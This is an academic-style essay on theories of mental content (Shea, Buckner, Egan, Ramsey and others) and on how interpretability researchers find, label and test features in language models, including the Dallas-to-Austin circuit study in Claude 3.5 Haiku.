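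In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) use Shea's answer to argue that language models could represent things despite having no evolutionary history, because learning and design can also establish functions. It is less clear how the answer applies to a network whose weights are set at random and never change. Such a network can't learn from feedback, but if people kept it running because its answers were useful, that might be enough for stabilisation.

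Lalor thinks content can begin within a single act. Suppose Swampman appears as an exact duplicate of Lalor, who is about to shoo away a fly, and both begin to move their hands. If there is no fly near Swampman, he will soon stop. If there is one, he will follow it with his eyes and keep waving, and by then, Lalor argues, the states that control his hand are about the fly. He thinks content requires some contact with the surroundings, so Swampman would have none if he were moved from planet to planet too quickly to complete one act of perception. Lalor reports that Millikan and the philosopher Karen Neander take a much stricter view, on which a being without an evolutionary history can't even start to learn, though it may go through similar motions.

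These replies make it easier to accept that Swampman initially lacks content, since on Davidson's, Shea's and Lalor's views he needn't lack it for long. But they don't show that content makes a difference to his movements. A brain state that gains content after five minutes may cause the same movement, by the same mechanism, in the sixth minute as in the fourth.

### Content from where learning is heading

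Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, proposes that a state's content depends on what the state is likely to track after further learning. His theory concerns systems that predict their own inputs and change when the predictions fail. Suppose an animal has a state *N* that occurs when it sees a duck or a plastic decoy. When *N* occurs, the animal expects feathers and quacking. The decoy provides neither, so the animal adjusts *N* to depend more on quacking. Such adjustments tend to continue until *N* tracks ducks well enough for the predictions to succeed.

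Buckner defines the content of *N* as whatever *N* is systematically likely to indicate better if properly functioning error correction changes it. On this definition, *N* already represents ducks while the animal still falls for decoys. The future doesn't have to affect the present, because the animal detects each error by comparing its current predictions with its current input. The theory also fits children's mistakes well. Buckner's three-year-old daughter called a tiger a "big kitty" at the zoo. He thinks her state already represented cats, even though she had never been better at telling cats from tigers.

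Swampman learns in the same way as Davidson, so his states seem to be heading towards the same contents. But Buckner's definition requires error correction that functions properly, and it is hard to say what that means for a being whose organs have no functions. The theory also builds these contents on simpler ones that come from evolution or conditioning, so it seems to depend on history in two places. Buckner could drop "properly" and refer to what the mechanism actually tends to do, but then a damaged mechanism would give its states whatever contents the damage led them towards.

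Buckner argues that frogs that would go on snapping at pellets forever lack this kind of content, because they can't correct their mistakes. A copied network with fixed weights seems to lack it too, because it can no longer change, however well the original learned.

The forward-looking theory also has its own version of screening off. Imagine two identical animals, one living among ducks and the other among decoys that quack and have feathers. Their learning is heading towards different contents, but given the same internal state and the same input, they will do the same thing now. The difference in their surroundings matters only later, when it affects their errors and which adjustments last. Facts about ducks therefore help shape future behaviour, much as facts about the light shaped the rat's. But the ducks' actual feathers and quacking produce these effects, so it is still unclear what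 the fact that ducks are the content adds to the explanation.

Attributing content can nevertheless help researchers predict behaviour when they don't know an animal's full internal state. Buckner describes an experiment in which ravens learned to use a peephole to find and steal food that an experimenter had hidden. Later they hid their own food while the peephole was open and a recording of another raven played. Although they could see no other bird, they guarded the food as they did when another raven was visibly watching. The researchers had predicted this by supposing that ravens represent seeing, not just the direction of a visible bird's gaze. The result supports attributing the first content rather than the second, but researchers with a complete record of a raven's brain could in principle have made the same prediction.

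### Content from present structure

Some theories base content on a *structural correspondence*, in which relations among internal states match relations among things in the world. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of a rat's place cells. Cells for neighbouring places strongly excite one another, so the connections between the cells match the layout of the rat's surroundings. The rat may use these connections to plan a route. A duplicate rat formed by chance would have the same correspondence from the start, and so would a copy of a network that worked similarly.

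Williams warns that correspondences are too common to be enough for content. For a correspondence to count, the system must exploit it, and this must help explain the system's success at some task. Landau and Keren raise a similar worry about claims that different AI models are coming to represent the world in similar ways. They report work by Gröger and colleagues showing that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations, and that many of the apparent similarities disappeared after controlling for this.

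The rat's internal connections affect its movements. They are part of *W*, so the present state doesn't screen them off, and changing them could change the rat's route. Their match with the maze can affect where the rat ends up without affecting its first steps. If someone rearranged the far end of the maze before the rat set out, the rat would still start in the same direction, but it might no longer reach the food. To call that a failure, we also need a reason to count reaching the food as the rat's task, and a swamp rat that has never eaten raises the same difficulty as Catcher.

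## What content explains about success and failure

A rat in a rearranged maze takes the same first steps as on any other day, so its brain and muscles explain those steps but not why the trip fails. Shea argues that content explains the difference between success and failure, because correct representation helps explain success and misrepresentation helps explain failure.

This proposal avoids the timing objection to Dretske, because a state that acquired its content during training already has that content when the animal acts. But it needs a standard of success, which can't just be whatever the researcher hoped the animal would do.

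### Task functions

Shea calls the outcomes that count as a system's successes its *task functions*. The system must produce such an outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of different inputs, and some process must have stabilised the outcome. In living things, this process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the organism's survival. In machines, it can be deliberate design.

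A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever we release it, but not because rolling there benefited it in the past. Certain bacteria use the earth's magnetic field to move towards oxygen-free water. Unlike the marble's rolling, this behaviour was stabilised by natural selection, but Shea doesn't count the outcome as robust. Even dead bacteria line up with a magnetic field. On his account, the bacteria therefore have no task function here and represent nothing.

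A system with a task function also needs a way to perform the task. Shea holds that internal states have content when they are related to the system's surroundings in ways it can exploit, and when the processes operating on those states use these relations to carry out the task step by step. The relation may be a correlation or a structural correspondence, like the match between a rat's place cells and the layout of its maze.

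Shea also explains why robustness, stabilisation and these relations often occur together. When an outcome helps an organism, selection and learning tend to make the organism produce it more reliably, and organisms commonly do this by keeping track of their surroundings. So a researcher who finds some of these properties in an animal has reason to expect the others.

### A monkey and two buckets

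In one of Shea's case studies, a trainer rewards a monkey for choosing whichever of two buckets contains more objects. The monkey's parietal cortex contains what Shea calls registers, one for each bucket, whose activity correlates with the number of objects in that bucket. The monkey reaches for the bucket whose register is more active.

Inside the monkey, one pattern of firing causes another until an arm moves. The same firing also carries out a procedure that concerns the buckets: pick out the objects on each side, add them up, compare the totals and choose the larger. According to Shea, the firing counts as this procedure because each part of it correlates with the fact needed for the corresponding step, such as the number of objects on the left.

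Suppose the left bucket holds nine nuts and the right one six. The left register is more active, so the monkey represents the left bucket as fuller, reaches for it and gets the larger number of nuts. On the next trial the left bucket holds nine nuts and the right one ten, but the left register is more active than it should be. The monkey reaches left again, perhaps with exactly the same movement, but this time it gets the wrong bucket because it wrongly represented the left one as fuller.

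If we explain the monkey's failure by saying that its left register represented too many nuts, we locate the mistake in the counting. We can then predict that the monkey will do better when the numbers are further apart, and that steadying its arm won't help. The sceptic could instead say, as with the dog, only that the monkey reached left and there were more nuts on the right. But those two facts would also hold if both registers had been accurate and someone had knocked the monkey's arm to the left. Content is most useful when a system goes through several internal steps, because we can then use it to identify which step went wrong.

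### The circularity objection

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith objected in 1996 to theories that define content by success. He argued that the match between a representation and the world "must be conceptually distinct from the fact of success" if it is to explain success (quoted in Artiga, *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*).

The objection applies most directly to theories like Millikan's, on which a state represents whatever condition explains why the behaviour it prompts succeeded in the past. Artiga's example is the white-browed scrubwren, a bird that trills when a predator approaches, causing other scrubwrens to flee. Fleeing helped their ancestors only when there was danger, and otherwise wasted time and energy, so on this kind of theory the trill means roughly that there is danger.

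Suppose someone explains why fleeing worked today by saying that the trill was true. By the theory's definition, this seems to mean that fleeing worked because the condition in which fleeing works was present. Shea, who developed this objection in 2007, compared such explanations to a joke in a Molière comedy. A would-be doctor says that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is only another name for its power to make people sleep.

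Artiga sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. On the standard theory, we explain what it is for a belief to be true by citing the success of the behaviour that such beliefs prompt.
2. If so, we can't explain the success of behaviour by citing true beliefs.
3. But true beliefs do help to explain success.
4. So the standard theory is false.

One could avoid the conclusion by denying the third step. Artiga advises against this, partly because it would be strange to work so hard on a theory of content and then grant that content explains nothing. The step is also very plausible in everyday cases. If John wants a beer, his correct belief that there is one in the fridge seems to be part of why he gets one.

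Shea allowed that citing a true representation explains a little. It rules out that the scrubwren escaped by luck, or because another animal drove the predator off. But he called this a thin explanation, because it only shows that one escape fits a general pattern and doesn't explain why true representations lead to success.

### Fisher's reply

Justin Fisher defends success-linked theories in *Representational Content and the Keys to Success*. He argues that attributions of content can give us good explanations of success. His stronger claim is that they can do this only under a theory that links content to success by definition. On this view, explaining success by content requires the link that Godfrey-Smith objects to.

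Fisher's first claim looks right when we compare two explanations of the monkey's successful choice:

- It worked because the monkey was in the state that works.
- It worked because the monkey represented the left bucket as having more nuts, and the left bucket did have more.

Only the second explanation shows what success depended on, so it supports predictions that "the state that works" does not. Reaching left will fail if someone secretly moves five nuts from left to right after the monkey has looked, but it will still work if someone spreads the nuts out or paints them instead.

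The second explanation can be informative even if a definition connects its content to success. Suppose a lottery's rules define the winning ticket as the one whose number the machine draws. It is informative to say that Ana won because she had ticket 4417 and the machine drew 4417, but hardly informative to say that she won because she had the winning ticket, even though they are the same ticket. Similarly, a theory may use past success to select "more nuts on the left" as the content, but whether there are more nuts on the left is a fact about the nuts, and we can count them without knowing what the monkey gained from its past choices.

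The objection is weaker still when a representation is new. Artiga describes how honeybees dance to direct other bees to nectar. The angle of the dance relative to gravity gives the direction of the nectar relative to the sun, and the number of waggles gives its distance. A bee may perform a dance that no bee has performed before, so the content of that dance can't come from its past successes. Defenders of the standard theory reply that selection favoured the general mapping from dances to places, which gives the new dance its content. If other bees then find nectar at that place, the dance's content can explain their success, because the dance had that content before any bee succeeded by following it. The same is true of the monkey when it first compares seventeen nuts with twenty-three.

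Fisher's stronger claim also has some merit. Shea points out that an internal state may correlate only roughly with predators but much more tightly with a certain pattern of shadow on the retina. If the tightest correlation determined content, the state would represent the shadow. It would then be true whenever the shadow was there, including the many times the animal fled when there was no predator, so we could infer very little from its truth about whether fleeing would help. A theory of content therefore needs some link with success if true content is to explain success, though this doesn't show that the link has to be part of the definition of content.

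The comparison of the two explanations was a little unfair to Godfrey-Smith because it left out a third, that the left bucket had more nuts and the monkey reached left. This explanation names the same condition and supports the same predictions about that reach without mentioning content. But it doesn't explain why the monkey keeps reaching for the bucket with more nuts.

Suppose the monkey chooses correctly on ninety trials out of a hundred. An injury then cuts its registers off from its senses. The registers now fluctuate at random, and the monkey chooses correctly on about fifty trials. On Shea's account, the registers keep the content that training gave them, so on those trials the monkey still represents the fuller bucket correctly and chooses it. Content explains each of these successes just as well as it explained each success before the injury. Only the correlation between the registers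 and the number of nuts explains why the monkey used to succeed on ninety trials.

This is why Shea requires such a relation as well as a link with success. The relation must have been in place when the behaviour was stabilised, and if circumstances haven't changed much since, it gives us a reason to expect the representation to be true. Shea admits that this gives him better predictions than the standard theory only in rather exotic cases, because the standard theorist can add that representations usually correlate with what they represent. He thinks the advantage is larger in explanation, since his theory shows how a system performs its task. Artiga argues that the extra requirement doesn't help, and that if the standard theory is circular then Shea's probably is too. Artiga seems right about the definition, which still mentions success. However, explaining the ninety correct choices by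 what the registers correlate with is not circular.

### Egan on computation and gloss

If the correlation explains so much of an organism's success, we might ask whether content adds anything to the explanation. Egan (2013) argues in *How to think about mental content* that a mathematical description of the mechanism and general facts about its normal surroundings are, strictly speaking, enough to explain that success.

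One of her examples is a filter in the neuroscientist David Marr's theory of vision. The filter takes in the intensity of light at each point of the image on the retina and calculates how it changes from point to point. Intensity often changes sharply at the edges of objects, so the filter helps an animal see where things are. But Egan stresses that it would compute the same mathematical function in a world where light behaved differently, or as part of an ear. Its inputs and outputs represent numbers wherever it is, but they represent light and edges only because we want to know how it contributes to seeing.

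Her second example is a theory of reaching in which the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. A sailor could use the same subtraction to plot a course to buried treasure, given the distance and bearing of both the ship and the treasure from the home port. The mathematical description captures what the brain and the sailor have in common. Describing the brain's subtraction in terms of hands and targets explains what it is for.

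Egan also imagines a visual mechanism called Visua, whose states correlate with the edges of objects on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an exact duplicate correlate with shadows and help its owner see just as well. A publisher wants one textbook to sell on both planets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. Readers on Earth dislike the new edition because they need an appendix to connect edgedows to the edges they wanted to know about. Egan concludes that content is mainly a gloss that helps a particular audience see how the theory answers their questions.

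The story shows that an author can choose a more or less general word to suit the reader, but not that the facts about Visua depend on the reader. Visua's states would correlate with edges on Earth however the textbook described them. Shea makes a similar point when he says that a system's context is as much a property of the system as its internal make-up is. Egan could accept this and still make her first objection to Shea, that choosing one such fact as the content depends on someone's interests.

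Egan's view of failure is harder to dismiss. In poor light, Visua may respond to a shadow as it normally responds to an edge. It hasn't broken down, and it computes the same function as always. According to Egan, we say that it misrepresents the shadow as an edge because its usual computation has failed at the task we set out to explain, seeing what is where. On this view, the computation and the poor light explain the failure, and calling it misrepresentation is a useful way to describe it.

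Egan's second objection to Shea's theory, in her review, is that we can explain an organism's success by robust correlations between its internal states and conditions in its surroundings, without mentioning content. Shea replies that correlations may explain how an organism reliably produces an outcome, but not why that outcome, rather than another it reliably produces, counts as a success.

An animal's training can settle that question, which nothing settled for Catcher, the machine that came together by chance. Suppose a second monkey reliably takes the *emptier* bucket. Its registers correlate with the numbers of nuts as well as the first monkey's do, and it produces its outcome just as robustly. A trainer may have taught it to do this by rewarding the smaller number. Or it may have learned to take the fuller bucket and then suffered an injury that reversed its choices. It is succeeding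 in the first case and failing in the second, even though its present correlations are the same in both.

Shea's reply therefore works against anyone who relies on correlations alone. Egan doesn't quite do that, because she starts with a success the theory is supposed to explain, such as seeing or grasping. They disagree about where the standard of success comes from. For the monkeys, Shea has the better answer, since the trainer's past rewards determine what counts as success whether or not any theorist is interested. It is less clear what would determine success for one small filter that serves many tasks.

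A critic could now add the rewards to the list and say, without mentioning content, that the monkey still chooses the fuller bucket because the registers correlate with the numbers and choosing that bucket brought food. If the critic cites each fact separately, Shea replies that the explanation becomes very complicated and misses why such facts tend to occur together. If the critic accepts that the facts form a real and useful kind but won't call it representation, Shea thinks the disagreement is only about a label. This second answer is fair, but it makes his claim more modest than it first sounded, because content then explains success by consisting of facts that explain it, and adds no further influence.

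### When a detector is only a detector

The philosopher William Ramsey raises a different worry, that theories such as Dretske's imply that representations are almost everywhere. When a state responds reliably to a condition and then causes something useful, Ramsey asks why we should say that it represents the condition, rather than just that it switches on at the right time. In an example that Shea takes from him, pulling a rifle's trigger sends the firing pin forward, which ignites the charge and fires the bullet. On some theories, the pin's movement represents that a finger has pulled the trigger. But we already understood how the rifle works, and we learn nothing new about it by calling one step a representation.

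Shea agrees about the rifle but thinks the monkey is different. Very different sensory signals can put a register in the same state, since the nuts may lie in a heap or in a row, and the monkey may hear the objects instead of seeing them. The monkey may also reach with different movements depending on where the bucket is. Shea calls this *bridging*. A description of only what happens at the monkey's senses and muscles would be a long list of unrelated cases, but they form a simple pattern once we mention the number of objects and the bucket that the monkey ends up with. Shea compares this to watching a teenager play a game on a phone whose screen we can't see. The thumbs seem to move at random until we find out what is happening to the character in the game.

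By this test, the unit in the two-weight network doesn't represent anything, because each input produces one level of activity and each level of activity produces one output. Dretske's rat is a closer case. The pattern of light reaching its eyes changes with where it stands, so if all these patterns produce the same state C, there is some bridging.

The test can give odd results in borderline cases. Shea considers a plant that closes its flowers in the evening. If it responds only to falling temperature, it represents nothing. If it also responds to fading light, it has two ways of detecting the evening, and its internal states may represent the time of day. Ramsey could reasonably ask why a second sensor should turn a detector into a representation. Shea grants that content can be present but explain very little. He says a thermostat that detects both warmth and sunlight may have states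 with content, but we would understand it about as well without mentioning that content.

Bridging shows that we need to mention distant things, such as the nuts, to see the pattern in what the monkey does. But a plain correlation between the registers and the number of nuts would account for the heaps, rows and sounds equally well, so bridging doesn't show that the registers have a content that can be false. To establish that they do, Shea still relies on the task function and its history.

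Robert Rupert answers Ramsey's kind of challenge on behalf of causal-informational theories, which base a state's content on what causes it or what it carries information about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the recent history of causal theories as largely an attempt to specify which causal links are the right ones. Rupert adds that the state should contribute to behaviour concerning the things that the best causal-informational theory assigns as its content, and that it should have acquired this role through distinctively cognitive processing. One of his examples of such processing is backpropagation, in which a network's errors determine how to adjust the connections in its earlier layers. Another is forming a single rule from a chain of steps that a system has repeatedly used to solve similar problems.

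The rifle's firing pin fails this test because a gunsmith, rather than learning, put it in place. A network trained by backpropagation to sort objects into two bins may pass. Suppose some of its internal units came to correlate with particular objects, and training kept the connections that produced these correlations because the correlations improved the network's answers. Then what the units carry information about helps explain how the network acquired its ability.

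Rupert's approach doesn't define content by success, so it avoids Godfrey-Smith's objection to success-linked theories. Truth should still usually affect whether the behaviour succeeds, because the behaviour has to concern the same things as the content. The approach has more trouble with the monkey that takes the emptier bucket. Whether the monkey is succeeding or failing, its behaviour concerns the numbers of nuts, and its registers learned to track those numbers. To tell whether it is succeeding, we again need to know what the trainer rewarded.

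### What is left for content to explain

These views differ on how to explain the trial on which the monkey took nine nuts instead of ten. On Shea's view, the false content explains the failure, because the monkey was performing a task it had been trained to do and one step of its procedure got the number wrong. For Egan, the computation and the circumstances explain what happened, and content helps us see that it was a failure at comparing numbers. Godfrey-Smith's objection implies that, if we define content by success, we learn little more from the false content than that the conditions for success were missing. Fisher thinks we learn a good deal more. Rupert's kind of content is most useful for explaining how the monkey became able to compare numbers at all, which makes it closer to Dretske's.

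Shea leaves open whether content is a cause, so even on his view the false content may not have caused the arm to move. He uses an example from Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, in which a square peg won't fit into a round hole of the same area. The peg's squareness explains why it won't fit, whatever the peg is made of, but on their view other physical properties of the particular peg and hole stop it from going in. Shea claims that content is at least relevant in the way squareness is, because it explains a pattern that many different brain processes and movements could produce.

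## How features in language models are found, labelled and tested

Shea could start from the monkey's task and look for brain states that correlate with the number of nuts. A language model uses the same lists of numbers to write about nuts, tax law and Texas, so researchers first have to find the states that might have content. Their great advantage over neuroscientists is that they can read every number in the model and change any of them while it runs.

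### Finding the features

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes activations for each token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that a single neuron, or unit in a layer, often responds to a mixture of unrelated things. One likely reason is *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that involves many neurons.

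Two neurons can represent three concepts in this way. If we plot the neurons' activations on the two axes of a graph, we can represent Texas, rain and music as three arrows of length 1 from the origin, 120 degrees apart. A text only about Texas might produce activations 2 units along the Texas arrow. That point measures −1 along each of the other two arrows, so treating negative values as zero leaves only Texas. If the text is about Texas and rain, each at strength 2, the same method finds only those two concepts but gives each a strength of 1. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are present at once.

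Nobody knows a large model's arrows in advance. To find them, researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, on the model's activations. It makes two calculations:

- *f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)
- *x̂* = *Df* + *c*

The list *x* holds the model's activations at one token. The encoder matrix *E* measures *x* along a large number of directions, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The resulting list *f* says how active each feature is, and it is usually much longer than *x*. The decoder matrix *D* then turns each feature's activity back into a direction and adds these together to give *x̂*, a reconstruction of *x*. Training adjusts both matrices and the constants *b* and *c* to make this quantity small:

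‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the features' activities at a rate λ that the researchers choose. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct *x* with thousands of active features, and nobody could say what any of them stood for. The researchers also fix the length of each decoder direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions long and the activities tiny.

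The penalty also affects which features appear. Suppose a concept is present at strength *s* and only one feature responds to it. The activity that minimises error plus penalty is *s* − λ/2, or zero if *s* is smaller than λ/2. With λ at 0.4, a strength of 2 gives an activity of 1.8 and a strength of 0.15 gives zero, so a feature can miss weak cases of the concept it responds to.

It can also miss strong cases. Suppose the directions for Texas and for law are at right angles, and a text about Texas law contains both at strength 1. Separate features for Texas and law would incur a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single "Texas law" feature, pointing halfway between them, would reconstruct the same activations with a penalty of about 1.41λ. An autoencoder with unused features can therefore reduce its loss by adding the narrow feature, and the general Texas feature may then not activate on a text that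 is plainly about Texas. This is probably one reason for *feature splitting*, in which researchers get more and narrower features when they make different choices about the autoencoder.

Ameisen and colleagues use a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. Language models contain attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons, which process the information at each token. The transcoder's features reproduce what the perceptrons do, so researchers can replace the perceptrons with them and run the altered model. For a small 18-layer model, the altered version had the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the researchers used only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Even so, the features left out much of what the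 model does.

### Writing and checking labels

After researchers find a feature, a person or, often, another language model reads the texts that activate it most and writes a short description. For example, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists GPT-4o-mini as the author of the label "geographical location names and associated entities" for a feature in the small model GPT-2.

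Another feature on Neuronpedia has two labels, "mentions of geographical locations, particularly places in Texas" and "references to Texas and its cultural identifiers". The strongest activations listed beside them are on the token "Tex", in words such as "Tex-Mex" and "Texan". One of these texts is about a restaurant that doesn't call itself Tex-Mex. The label "words that begin with *Tex*" would fit these examples at least as well as one about places. We could choose between these labels by testing whether the feature responds to an article about Houston that never uses the letters "Tex", and to a story about a cowboy called Tex in Nevada.

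We can test a label by giving it to a person or a model and asking them to predict from it alone how active the feature will be on new texts. According to Neuronpedia, the Texas feature is active on 0.039% of tokens, so someone who always predicted that it would be inactive would be right more than 99.9% of the time. A fair test therefore has to include near misses, such as the story about the cowboy, and enough texts that activate the feature. Some of those texts should activate it only weakly, because a label based only on the strongest examples may do badly on the weak ones.

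Even a label that predicts activations perfectly only describes what the feature correlates with. Landau and Keren argue that correlation can't determine a state's content because, as with Stich's rat, one state correlates with many things. A label also leaves out what the feature does. Neuronpedia's list of tokens that the Texas feature makes more likely includes "Mex" and "icans", along with "istani" and other fragments with no obvious connection to Texas. This suggests that part of what the feature does is complete words that begin with "Tex".

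### Testing what a feature does

Researchers test what a feature does by setting its activity to zero, pushing it below zero or raising it far above its normal level, and then running the rest of the model. If the output changes, the feature had some causal role in producing it, whatever its label.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is typically active just before the model writes "Austin" but makes "Austin" less likely. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, though they are unsure why there are so many of them. Anyone who labelled this feature from its activating texts would probably write "about to say Austin". That label isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't tell us whether the feature makes "Austin" more or less likely. The feature might represent that "Austin" is likely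 and also reduce its probability, much as the old dog that hated rain represented the coming walk and crept under the table.

Some labels describe a feature's causal role but not its content. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, use "say X" for features that make a particular token X more likely, such as "say Austin". If someone explains that the model wrote "Austin" because its "say Austin" feature was active, we learn which part of the model made the token more likely, but little else. The explanation is close to that of Molière's doctor, who says opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

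A label that is accurate in general can also mislead about a feature's role in a particular output. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that is active on texts about law and government in Texas, but it also helped the model name the capital of Texas in answer to a question unrelated to law.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completed it with "Austin". It may have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it may have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

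The researchers used a transcoder with 30 million features. They graphed the features active on this sentence and their effects on one another, and grouped features with related labels. The "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which together with "capital" features activated "say Austin". The graph also showed a shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that skipped "Texas".

The graph describes the transcoder's version of the model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. They had settled the labels and groups before measuring any effects. When they pushed the "Dallas" features below zero, the "Texas" features weakened while the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, the model wrote words that weren't the names of capitals.

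For the main test, they ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which "California" features became active. When they then suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas sentence and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence that the model's intermediate state affects its answer. The sentence still mentioned Dallas, so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain the new answer. It is weaker evidence about the content of that state. The researchers took the "California" features from a run in which the model was about to write "Sacramento", so the label "pushes towards Sacramento" would predict the same result. We could test the two labels by activating the same features in a sentence about a state's largest city. If the model answered "Los Angeles", only the label "California" would fit both results.

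In a similar experiment, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found "antonym" features active in all three. When they replaced these with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym in each language. The same change affected the output differently in each language, and the simplest way to describe all these effects is in terms of synonyms. This is like the bridging that Shea found in the monkey. However, they had to make the synonym features about six times as active as in the English prompt, which leaves some doubt about whether the model ever uses them in quite this way.

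Where a feature is active can matter as much as its label. When the model writes a rhyming couplet, features for a possible rhyme, such as "rabbit", are sometimes active at the end of the first line, before it has written the second. In 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues activated "rabbit" or "green" features at that point, and the model ended the next line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. They tried the same kind of change at other tokens in one poem, and it had no effect.

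### What the Dallas graph may have got wrong

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they warn that even these explanations capture only a small part of what the model does. Some of the difference between the transcoder and the model ends up in "error" terms that nobody can interpret. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added a way to explain these patterns in terms of features.

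A successful intervention is not always independent evidence for the graph, because the technique holds activations fixed up to a certain layer, which guarantees that some effects inside the model will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the final output, such as the change to "Sacramento".

A more recent paper, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), argues that these transcoders can replace a calculation with several steps by a sum of one-step calculations that gives the same results. The paper demonstrates this in a small logical model whose workings are known, and finds preliminary signs of it in real language models. A transcoder feature can write to every later layer, so a "Dallas" feature could promote "Austin" directly. Leaving out the "Texas" feature would then reduce the transcoder's training penalty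 for active features.

This bias should make the transcoder leave out intermediate steps, so it gives us no reason to think that the transcoder added the "Texas" step. Because of the bias, though, the shortcut may exist only in the transcoder and not in Claude.

### When a feature counts as a representation

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions in 2023 for saying that a state represents a property. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, restate them roughly as follows:

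- **Information:** the state carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the state could misrepresent the property.

The texts that activate a feature are evidence of what information it carries, and interventions are evidence of how the model uses it. Misrepresentation is harder to show. After the swap, the model had "California" features active while it processed a question about Dallas, but the researchers caused this apparent mistake, like the experimenter with the electrode in Dretske's dark box.

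Lindsey and colleagues also describe a mistake that the model made without the researchers intervening. Features that represent being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. In one case, the model recognised a researcher's name and invented a paper by that person. The features that the name activated were wrong if they represent that the model *knows the answer*. But if they represent only that the name is *familiar*, they were right, and the error was in using familiarity to determine whether to answer. Labelling the features isn't enough to establish which they represent, because familiar names and known answers usually go together.

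Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables the system to behave robustly in relation to that thing, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind this behaviour. Yetman does not claim that all four conditions are necessary.

By information Yetman means mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces our uncertainty about another:

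*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

*H*(*X*) is the entropy of *X*, its average unpredictability, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the entropy that remains once we know *Y*. Suppose half of a set of texts are about Texas, and a feature is active on 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Before we look at the feature, our uncertainty about whether a text is about Texas is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Afterwards about 0.47 bits remain, so the feature carries about 0.53 bits of information about whether a text is about Texas.

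Something can carry information about many things it doesn't represent, and Yetman's other conditions are meant to rule these out. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink at the factory that printed it. Someone who navigates with the map behaves in ways that depend on the streets but not on the ink, so the map represents only the streets. The same reasoning could help with the "Tex" feature, which carries information about both Texas and spelling. What it represents would depend on whether the model uses it to get facts about Texas right, to finish words, or both.

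Unlike Shea, Yetman requires only that behaviour be robust, not that it succeed, because a man who holds his map upside down is still using a map even though he gets lost every time. That seems right about the map, but none of Yetman's four conditions mentions error, and a state could perhaps meet them all even if nothing would count as its being wrong. Anyone who thinks content must be capable of error would have to add Harding's third condition or a standard of success like Shea's. Yetman also leaves open whether language models represent the wider world or only features of text.

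### Concepts and whole propositions

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers argues that we need to know which propositions a model represents, not only which concepts are active in it. A concept such as "Texas" is neither true nor false by itself. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". We also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition. If a model represents that a certain group of people is unsuccessful, it might be stating this as a fact, supposing it for the sake of argument or aiming to bring it about.

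In the Dallas case, we can infer a proposition from how the features work together. The "Texas" features affect the answer as if they meant "the state in question is Texas", which can be true or false. But no feature in the simplified graph means that Austin is the capital of Texas. If the model represents this fact, it may do so in the connections from "Texas" and "capital" to "say Austin". This fits Chalmers's distinction between current judgements, which a network would encode in its activations, and standing beliefs, which it would encode in its weights. A list of active features would therefore leave out much of what the model seems to know.

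### Causal abstraction

Some researchers start with an algorithm and ask whether the network carries it out. The theory of *causal abstraction* makes this question precise. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if we can match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network so that changing a variable and changing the matching part always have corresponding effects.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. It shows two pairs of objects and asks whether the relation within one pair, same or different, is also the relation within the other. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in the left pair, compares those in the right pair, and then compares the two results. To test whether a network works like this, we can run it on two inputs:

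| Input | Left pair | Right pair | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | diamond, diamond (same) | smile, frown (different) | no |
| Source | star, circle (different) | smile, smile (same) | no |

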